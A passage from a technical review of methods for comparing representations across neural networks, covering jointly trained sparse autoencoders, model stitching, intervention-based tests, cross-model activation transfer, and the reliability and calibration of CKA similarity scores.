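The researchers also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each network separately. Only 38% of the shared concepts had a reasonably similar vector in the ViT's own SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, separately trained SAEs also differ from one another, so without a comparison between two of them, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from joint training.

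### Forcing networks to use the same concepts

In a universal SAE, the same photograph can activate different numbered concepts in different networks. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) requires the active concepts to be the same. It sums each concept's score over all the networks, keeps the k concepts with the highest totals, and sets the rest to zero in every network. The networks can still activate the selected concepts with different strengths. A second part of the loss trains each network's code to reconstruct the other networks' activations.

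They trained SPARC on DINO, the image half of CLIP and the text half of CLIP, using images and captions from the Open Images collection. To test whether a concept means the same thing in two networks, they took the 50 images that activated it most in each and counted the labels. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the Jaccard similarity is

J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b),

where both sums run over the labels. For example, if the top images show 40 gulls and 10 terns in one network, and 30 gulls and 20 terns in the other, J is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67.

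| Method | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.80 |
| Same selected concepts, without rebuilding other networks | 0.73 |
| Separate selection, with rebuilding of other networks | 0.26 |
| Separate selection, without rebuilding other networks | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from the shared selection. If the method doesn't select a concept for an image, the concept's strength is zero in every network, so all the networks' top images for that concept must come from the same pool. The score of 0.80 therefore shows that the method produces consistent concepts, but not that DINO and CLIP would each have activated them independently.

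In most of the settings that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared, the requirement also made each network's code worse at rebuilding that network's own activations, though the improvement in rebuilding the other networks' activations was two to three times as large.

### Translation and concept consistency

These methods pursue different goals under the name of concept alignment. Dhimoila and colleagues separate these goals by distinguishing translation from concept consistency. They also distinguish matching for each input from matching only in distribution. Let E₁ and D₁ be the encoder and decoder for network A, E₂ and D₂ those for network B, and a and b the two networks' activations for the same photograph.

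| | For each input | In distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | D₂(E₁(a)) = b | Translated activations have the same distribution as B's own |
| Concept consistency | E₁(a) = E₂(b) | The two sets of codes have the same distribution |

The losses for the left column are average squared differences, ‖D₂(E₁(a)) − b‖² for translation and ‖E₁(a) − E₂(b)‖² for consistency. The losses for the right column compare distributions, so they do not require the same photographs for both networks. The translation loss projects the activations onto many random directions and compares the distributions along each one. The consistency loss compares the distribution of each numbered concept's strengths between the two networks. An ordinary reconstruction loss, ‖D₁(E₁(a)) − a‖², makes each code describe its own network.

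If a concept's strengths in A and B match on every input, their distributions also match, but the reverse is not true. For example, if gulls and terns are equally common in a collection, concept 12 could stand for gulls in A and terns in B and still have the same distribution of strengths in both.

Consistency implies translation if both autoencoders rebuild their own activations perfectly. If E₁(a) = E₂(b), then applying D₂ to both sides gives D₂(E₁(a)) = b. For translation to imply consistency, D₂ must also be one-to-one, meaning that no two codes produce the same activations. A dictionary larger than its layer breaks this condition, although sparsity could restore it for the codes that occur.

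Dhimoila and colleagues explain how training could produce translation without consistency. Suppose the encoder for A learns "gull" as concept 12 and the encoder for B learns it as concept 40. Each decoder can then store a gull vector under both numbers. Either code correctly rebuilds the activations of both networks, but the same photograph of a gull activates concept 12 in A and concept 40 in B. Merging the two concepts would require several coordinated changes, so training can get stuck with both.

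### The link to canonical correlation analysis

If the encoders are linear, concept consistency reduces to CCA. Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of the two networks for n inputs, and let P and Q be their encoders, each producing K concepts. The consistency loss is

(1/n) ‖XP − YQ‖².

Setting P and Q to zero would make this loss zero, so Dhimoila and colleagues require the codes to be whitened, which means that the concepts in each code are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Expanding the square then gives

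2K − (2/n) tr(PᵀXᵀYQ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Divided by n, those entries are the correlations between same-numbered concepts in the two networks. Minimising the loss therefore means maximising the sum of these correlations, which is what CCA does.

Rotating both codes in the same way leaves the loss unchanged, so the solution could contain mixtures of "blue" and "hooked" instead of the concepts themselves. SAEs use sparsity to choose among these rotated solutions.

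Dhimoila and colleagues derive the same encoders for translation combined with self-reconstruction. Their derivation treats the reconstruction error as equal for all whitened codes, which is true if the activations vary equally in every direction, but not in general. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another in both networks, and the correlation between the networks is 0.9 for the high-variance direction and 1 for the low-variance one. CCA picks the low-variance direction first. A translator limited to one concept would keep the high-variance direction, because it explains far more of the other network's variance. When variances differ between directions, translation therefore favours those with high variance, as CKA does.

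### What each objective achieves

To see which goals each loss achieves in real networks, Dhimoila and colleagues trained SAEs on a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using the ordinary reconstruction loss plus different combinations of these losses. The dictionaries had eight times as many entries as the layers had neurons.

Their benchmark scores translation and consistency separately. To test consistency, they train a classifier on only a few concepts from one network, then apply the same weights to the concepts with the same numbers in the other. They also delete the concepts relevant to one task and check whether the other network loses the ability to do that task but keeps its other abilities. The translation score includes similar tests on the dictionary vectors and two measures of how well one network's code rebuilds the other's activations.

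| Additional loss | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Translation, in distribution | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Consistency, in distribution | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Both, in distribution | 0.143 | 0.000 |

Training for translation gave little consistency, and training for consistency gave no better translation than no alignment. The paper's appendix reports a score of 0 for the SAE trained for consistency when its concepts are tested on the same network that supplied the classifier. This is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.602 across networks. But a similar experiment on two language models had no such zeros and showed the same split. Training for translation gave 0.661 for translation and 0.309 for consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.232 and 0.671.

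The split does not always occur. In a test on artificial data with known factors, training for translation alone gave 97.5% of the shared factors the same number in both dictionaries. Those dictionaries had at most 56 entries for activations with 64 dimensions, so their decoders could be one-to-one, as the theory requires. The dictionaries for the real networks had many more entries than the layers had dimensions.

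On the vision networks, Dhimoila and colleagues also compared a crosscoder and a universal SAE with their coupled SAE, which combines all the losses.

| Method | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, combined code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Coupled SAE, 1% of data paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The crosscoder's high consistency depends on giving both networks the same combined code. When each encoder was used alone, consistency fell to zero. This test is demanding because crosscoder training never uses one encoder without the other, and a researcher who compares two networks on the same inputs can always use both encoders.

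### How much paired data alignment needs

The coupled SAE needs few inputs that have been run through both networks. The researchers kept the correct pairing for a small share of the training images and shuffled the rest. They then applied the per-input losses only to the correctly paired images and the distribution losses to all the images. With 1 image in 100 paired, the translation score was 0.732 and the consistency score was 0.795, at least as good as with the per-input losses on all the data. With 1 in 1,000, the scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544.

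This saves little when comparing two vision networks, since any photograph shown to both is a pair. It matters more when comparing an image network with a text network, because good captions are scarce. Alignment was also harder between images and text. With 1 pair in 1,000, the scores between the image and text halves of CLIP-type models were about 0.51 and 0.55, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.35 from using the per-input losses on all the pairs.

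One method needs no pairs and instead requires an input to return to its starting point after translation from A to B and back. It did not work, scoring only 0.072 for translation and 0.000 for consistency.

### Checking the scores against human judgement

Dhimoila et al. asked eight volunteers, recruited from colleagues and relatives, whether concepts with the same number in different networks looked alike. In each of 2,063 trials, a volunteer saw the images that most activated a concept in one network, then chose between the top images for the same-numbered concept in another network and those for a random concept.

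| Concepts | Same-numbered concept chosen |
|---|---|
| From SAEs trained without alignment | 51.7% |
| From coupled SAEs, poor transfer between networks | 58.6% |
| From coupled SAEs, good transfer between networks | 66.5% |

Volunteers who guessed would choose the same-numbered concept 50% of the time. The odds of choosing it were 1.5 times as high for concepts with good transfer as for those with poor transfer (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81). The volunteers therefore agreed with the benchmark to some extent, but they still chose the random concept in a third of the trials with good transfer. The study selected concepts by how well a classifier transferred, so it does not validate the other parts of the benchmark.

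Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have no ground-truth concepts to check against, so good transfer may not always mean that two concepts have the same meaning. Training also requires balancing several losses, and they tested the method on a limited range of networks and datasets. The method focuses on concepts that networks share and does not explicitly model those that only one network has, which are often what a researcher comparing two networks most wants to find.

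## The case for testing by intervention

Layer scores and concept dictionaries can show what information a network holds, but not whether the network uses it. In the bird example, networks A and B both represent the sky, but only B relies on it.

Researchers who favour interventions think that no method can show that two networks share a computation just by observing them run normally. A computation is a chain of causes and effects, so a claim about how a network computes its output is also a claim about what would have happened if some part of the network had behaved differently. To test that claim, a researcher has to change or exchange parts and check that the outputs change as predicted.

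Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, adds that activations can vary along directions that have no effect on behaviour. CKA counts such directions too.

### Model stitching

RSVC's replacement test intervenes on one network. Model stitching joins two, connecting the lower layers of A to the upper layers of B through a small map, the stitch. Only the stitch is trainable. If a(x) is the activation vector that A's lower layers produce for input x, g stands for B's upper layers and s for the stitch, the joined network computes g(s(a(x))). The stitching penalty is

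min over s of error(g(s(a(x)))) − error(B).

A penalty of zero means that B's upper layers work as well with A's activations as with their own.

The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Researchers usually choose a linear map plus a constant, and in a convolutional network they apply the same map at every position in the image. But some map is necessary. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and found that connecting two networks without one gave an error above 99%.

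In one experiment, researchers combined the upper layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with lower layers from other networks. One of these networks was also trained on ImageNet, and another on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The original AlexNet had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet.

| Layers replaced | Error, lower layers from ImageNet | Error, lower layers from Places |
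|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the training data, but the fifth was much less so. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are specific to the task.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) applied the method more widely. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% more error. On ImageNet, the lower layers of networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched into a network trained with labels, with up to 5% more error. As a control, the researchers stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the increase in error was large, especially at later layers.

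Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is a better tool than CKA for studying representations. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but a stitch can filter them out. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, its accuracy rose.

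The four-photograph example shows the same contrast. In case A, where CKA is 0.02, a stitch that multiplies X's neurons by 0.1 and 10 reproduces Y exactly, so the penalty is zero. In case B, where CKA is 0.9999, the penalty is also zero if the layers above Y use only "blue". If they answer according to "sky", which X lacks, the best linear stitch gets three of the four photographs right. Stitching therefore detects a missing concept only when the upper layers depend on it.

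The two kinds of measure are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error of a stitched model. However, Case A shows that a stitch can succeed even when CKA is close to zero.

### Stitches between layers with different information

Suppose a third network, C, represents the blue jay's tail but not the sky. A researcher stitches C's lower layers to B's upper layers, which rely on the sky. Training the stitch on species labels can map C's tail direction to B's sky direction. The joined network then names blue jays correctly, even though its two halves learned to use different evidence.

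Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases like this using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. They trained one network on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape, and another on plain colours only. They then stitched the lower layers of the colour network into the shape network. On images where colour and digit agreed, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

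The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain coloured images with no digits, and connected it to a network trained on grey digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer.

They then replaced the lower layers with artificial activations. They chose a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and stitched these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 96.6% at the third, and 100% at the last three. By comparison, the intact network classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

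Another test joined the lower layers of an ImageNet network to the upper layers of a network that recognised ten bird species from pictures of their songs. Stitched at the last layer, the combined network sorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task.

Smith and colleagues think such stitches succeed because the representations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. Ten cluster centres in a layer with hundreds of neurons are usually linearly independent, and a linear map can then send each centre to any chosen point, including one that B's upper layers classify correctly. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise around the random vectors.

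A successful stitch at a late layer may therefore show little more than that A has already separated the classes. Success at an early layer of a network trained on natural photographs is harder to explain this way, since the classes still overlap there and the clustered noise failed at the same depth. But Smith and colleagues trained their stitches only briefly and suspect that longer training might have made the noise work at earlier layers too. Brief training also makes a failed stitch ambiguous, because a good linear map may exist that training did not find.

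Stitches can also connect layers that do different jobs. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that activations from a late layer of one small ResNet could replace those of a much earlier layer in another with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for the reason by stitching networks to themselves, where each layer should be its own best match. When they trained the stitch on labels, this was true for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18s and 24% in small vision transformers, compared with 100% for CKA.

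In one ResNet-18, the output of the eighth block could be stitched in place of the output of the first with no loss of accuracy. But the stitched activations looked nothing like normal first-block activations, and a detector could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Training the stitch had produced unnatural inputs that happened to make the upper layers give the right answers.

### Stricter stitches

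Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which fits the stitch so that its output is as close as possible to B's own activations for the same image, without using the labels. With direct matching, every layer matched itself best. Between ResNets trained from different random weights, direct matching identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for stitches trained on labels and 96% for CKA. On the vision transformers, direct matching did little better than guessing, at 12%, while CKA reached 35%.

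Direct matching does not solve the problem of networks C and B, though. If the tail and the sky always appear together in the photographs, a stitch that turns one into the other also produces activations close to B's own.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply to Smith and colleagues with a method that breaks such correlations. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the first network's lower layers respond almost exactly as they do to the original. They train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary images. A synthetic image that produces nearly the same response in C as a photograph of a blue jay may contain no sky. B will then respond to it differently than to the photograph, so the stitch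 learns the wrong output and does badly on real photographs.

The test used ResNet-18s that classify CIFAR-10 images. One network was trained on images with added pixels whose colours indicated the class. Ordinary stitches from this network into a normally trained one reached high similarity in the deep layers, even with direct matching. With the synthetic images, similarity fell to chance, but it fell less for a network that differed only in its random starting weights.

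The targets have to come from the second network. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used class labels instead, the synthetic images made little difference. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar the networks really are, and that they tested only image classifiers. The synthetic images also need not resemble photographs, so two networks that respond to every real photograph in the same way could still get a low score. This may partly explain why similarity was consistently highest between networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs.

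Even this stricter stitch could miss the difference between networks A and B. Both networks represent the tail and the sky, so a synthetic image that matches A's activations for a blue jay would have to contain both features. The stitch could pass information about the sky to B and succeed, because it leaves out A's upper layers, which don't use that information. A researcher has to change the tail and sky concepts separately in the intact networks to find the difference.

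### Swapping one variable in both directions

Grant exchanges only the part of the activations that affects a chosen behaviour, and requires the exchange to work in both directions. Most experiments use small networks that do number tasks. In one task, a network reads 1 to 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of responses, so it has to keep count.

The method learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, that moves the relevant information into the same few coordinates. A diagonal matrix D has ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If h_A and h_B are activations of the two networks for different inputs, the swap replaces h_B with

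Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

For example, if A has counted three symbols and B has counted five, B should give three responses after the swap. The score is the fraction of new swaps where the network behaves as predicted.

Grant argues that this is a stricter test than a one-way stitch, which can succeed with some usable activations for each behaviour, even if they don't capture the natural variation in B's own activations. The method showed that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task. It works best when the researcher can say exactly what should happen after a swap, which is easy for counting and much harder for recognising birds.

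### Comparing sets of variants

Sun and Toneva wanted to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use interventions to make variants of each network that keep its algorithm, then test whether they can distinguish the two sets of variants by the distances between representations.

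In each round, their procedure takes two variants of network 1 and two of network 2. It checks whether a variant of network 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of network 2, then makes the same check starting from network 2. Distance here is the error that remains when a linear map predicts one variant's activations from the other's, in both directions. If s is the number of times the sibling is closer in n rounds, then

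congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two sets are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If the sibling is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

The formula can give a congruity of 1 even when the two checks disagree completely. If network 1's variants lie close together and network 2's are widely scattered, the sibling could always be closer in the first check and never in the second. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one unless the two checks agree.

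Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on their 600 networks that check lists for the numbers 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. A compiler turned each algorithm into a transformer, and they then trained 100 variants of each transformer, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. The training required interventions on a variant to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the original.

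Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity, while the average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. If variants of the same algorithm were closer overall, these averages mean that they were closer in about 79% of comparisons within the sorting group and 99.5% between the groups. Since the variants differed so much in size, the procedure can't have been grouping them by architecture alone. But the researchers used their knowledge of each algorithm to make the variants, which made the test favourable in one respect.

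For real language models, Sun and Toneva had to make variants another way. They chose a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had identified which attention heads GPT-2 and Pythia models use for this task and found that the two families do it differently. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of the unused heads with those from a sentence in which the names were swapped. They measured the distances on 200 sentences.

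Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The high values within families are more informative because they cover models of very different sizes. The low value between families fits the earlier studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, and the test can't separate these differences from a difference in algorithm. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than the rest, and the researchers could not establish why.

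### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva also prove how far the distance between two networks' representations, d, limits the distance between their algorithms, D. They define D as the greatest distance from any variant in one set to the nearest variant in the other. Their two main results are

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

Each κ is the greatest distance between two variants of the same algorithm, and Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ. The theorems assume that the representations preserve the relevant internal activity up to an error ω, and that a small change in that activity changes the representations by at most L times as much. They also assume that a linear map can predict the output from each layer, and each layer from the output, with an error below δ.

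The first result shows why the score for a single pair can fail. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.5, D could be as large as 1 even when d and all the errors are zero. Two networks can therefore have nearly identical representations and still implement algorithms whose variants are far apart. Comparing sets helps because the distances between siblings show how much the representations vary when the algorithm stays the same. A distance between two networks is evidence of different algorithms only if it is large compared with the distances between siblings.

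The assumption about δ is the hardest to meet. The middle layer of a bird network may record the bird's pose and the background, which no linear map could recover from a list of species. δ is then large, which loosens the upper limit on D and can push the lower limit below zero, where it is uninformative. The comparison also depends on which variants the researcher makes. Switching off unused attention heads produces only some of the networks that implement an algorithm, so siblings may look more alike than the algorithm requires.

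### Moving activations between language models

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared similarity with intervention on the same four models. Three of them, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, predict each token from the ones before it. The fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder that reads the whole text at once.

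In the first stage, which measured similarity, CKA between the first three models ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 in the middle layers. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, ranged from 0.19 to 0.43.

In the second stage, a small network learned to predict one model's middle-layer activations from another's. A prediction for a new question counted as correct if it was closer to the target model's activations for that question than to its activations for any of 19 other questions. Guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

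The third stage inserted the predicted activations into the target model while it generated text. The prompt was only "Answer:", and the prediction replaced the activations at the prompt's last position after a middle layer. A trial succeeded if the generated text's activations were closer to those of the original question than to those of the other 19 questions. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the prediction for a different question. Each pair of models had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions.

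| From → to | Correct question found from predicted activations | Correct question found after insertion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Insertion worked for only one pair, even though the predictions for the other two were as good or better. Similar activations therefore did not guarantee that one model could use the other's activations. The positive result is modest. Insertion succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. Most of the successful outputs were related to the question but did not answer it. For example, after the insertion for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

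The two failures don't show that Mistral computes its answers differently. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the insertion may have been at the wrong layer, or that the compressed 4-bit version of Mistral may have responded badly to a change at a single position. Phi-3 was also run in 4-bit form, so compression alone would not explain why insertion worked in Phi-3 but not in Mistral.

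## Can a layer similarity score be trusted?

Most researchers who report a layer similarity score want to know whether two networks differ in a way that matters. A useful score should therefore fall when a change affects what a network can do, and stay high when it doesn't. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) called these properties sensitivity and specificity, and tested CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance (the gap that remains after rotating one layer onto the other) for both.

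### Sensitivity and specificity

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Such networks make very similar predictions on ordinary text, so their corresponding layers should be similar. PWCCA failed the test because it rated layer 7 of the first network as less similar to layer 7 of the second than to every other layer of the first. CKA did better, rating the second network's layer 7 as more similar to the first's layer 7 than the first's own layers 4 and 10 were. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

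For the sensitivity test, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier was 80% accurate with all the components, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a similarity score more than a new random seed did.

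| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore did not detect that the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the weight CKA gives the strongest components. The same weighting hid the missing concept in case B of the four-photograph example.

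Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a more general one. From each collection of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. They used rank correlation to check whether representations further from the reference, according to each measure, also differed more from it in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly.

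| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Classifier trained on the layer, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Classifier trained on the layer, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole network, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole network, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
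| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole network, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures did well in the first two rows, which concern what a classifier can read out of a layer. They did worse in the other three, which concern how the network itself behaves on unusual sentences. Layer scores seem to be better evidence about the information a layer holds than about what the network will do with it. Ding and colleagues suggest that the very low values may also be due to the networks' accuracies varying less in the last two tests than in the third.

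The third test also shows that some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds reflects real differences between networks. The test used 100 networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. They performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences best, using only activations recorded on ordinary sentences.

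### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tried to change the CKA score without changing a network's behaviour. They started with a network that classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, then trained it further to keep its outputs the same while making its CKA heatmap match a target they had chosen.

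Researchers could make all the layers look alike at 85.5% accuracy, or all look different at 85.4%. They could also produce heatmaps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy never falling below 85.3%. In another experiment, they made the heatmaps of ResNets two, four and five times the normal width look like that of a normal-width one, which removed the structure typical of wide networks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

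A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible. Suppose a researcher copies a layer's activation matrix and moves one photograph's activations further and further from the rest. The CKA between the original and the copy then approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D.

Here n is the number of photographs, x is the moved photograph's original activation vector, measured from the layer's mean, and D estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses. With 10,000 photographs, a D of 25 and an x of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 photographs have not moved. The direction in which the outlier moved accounts for nearly all the variance, so CKA compares little else.

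Moving the representations of a whole group of images has a similar effect over much shorter distances. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Such a shift does not affect a later layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. They also trained a network to make all its layers look alike, and found that training had similarly moved part of one class far away from everything else.

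The changes in CKA reflect real changes in the distances between photographs, which a researcher who cares about the arrangement of the inputs would want the score to capture. The error is treating the score as a measure of what the network does. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular heatmap, and Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied. But the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found in large ResNets are a natural example of the same effect. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with downloaded networks whose training history is unknown.

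### How the choice of inputs affects the score

Two networks can look alike because they received the same photographs. For example, two photographs of gulls against a blue sky have similar pixels, so the early layers of almost any network will give them similar activations. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

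In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random ResNets by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one, and got a CKA of 0.99 between their first layers. A trained ResNet and a fine-tuned copy of it scored only 0.95, although they should have much more in common.

Their correction removes the part of each similarity table that the pixels can explain. If K is a layer's table of similarities between inputs and K₀ is the same table computed from the raw pixels, they replace K with K − αK₀, choosing α to make the remainder as small as possible. They then set any negative eigenvalues to zero, which makes the result a valid similarity table, and compute CKA as usual. The random pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected. But this demonstration used only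 20 images, and CKA is badly inflated when it is computed for a wide layer on so few inputs.

A larger test gave the same result in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with each of 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and checked which pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA could not distinguish any of the 50 pairs from random ones, while the corrected version distinguished all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version could distinguish any.

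The correction matters most when each comparison uses different data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in its own language. English made up the largest part of the original training data, so they expected more change for languages less like it. The rank correlation with the expected order was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for the corrected version, though four languages are a small sample. The correction hardly helped in predicting accuracy on corrupted images, where it raised the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues expect both versions to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks are given the same dataset.

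The mix of categories in the dataset also affects the score. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates whenever the images cover many categories. Suppose two layers each have 9 directions of variance 10 that separate ten kinds of object, and 90 directions of variance 1 that distinguish images of the same kind. The layers agree perfectly on the first 9 directions and not at all on the other 90. Half of each layer's variance is unshared, but CKA is 900/990, or 0.91. If both networks were shown images of only one kind, CKA would be about 0.

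In the paper's comparison of vision models, the models with the lowest capacity matched most closely under CKA. The paper's proposed explanation is that small networks have no room for unusual representations and keep only what any competent classifier needs. Restricting the images to dog breeds exposed differences between architectures that the wider set had hidden. But breeds are also categories, so if a network has learned to tell them apart, this test removes only the coarser categories.

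### Similarity that arises by chance

CKA is usually above zero even for two layers that have nothing to do with each other. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić trace this to the width of the layers and the number of inputs. With n inputs, the squared covariance between two unrelated neurons of variance 1 averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up these squares over every pair of neurons, so for layers of widths d₁ and d₂ the expected total is

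d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA's denominator does not grow fast enough to cancel this. For two unrelated layers of equal width d, whose neurons are independent and equally variable, the score expected by chance is about d / (n + d), where n is the number of inputs. Layers of 1,024 neurons would score about 0.5 with 1,024 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score, but wider networks can still get higher scores just because they are wider.

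CKA can also overstate the similarity of networks that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers contain a common signal plus independent noise, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the signal is. In a very wide layer of this kind, all pairs of different inputs become about equally dissimilar, so the two layers' similarity tables match because neither contains much detail.

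Depth inflates scores in a second way. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance scores will usually be well above the average. This inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it still favours deeper networks, which also tend to be wider.

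Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the rows of one activation matrix in place and shuffle the rows of the other, so that a gull in one network is paired with, say, a penguin in the other. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. With exactly 200, they sort the resulting scores together with the real one and take the 191st of the 201 values as a threshold τ. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

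(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

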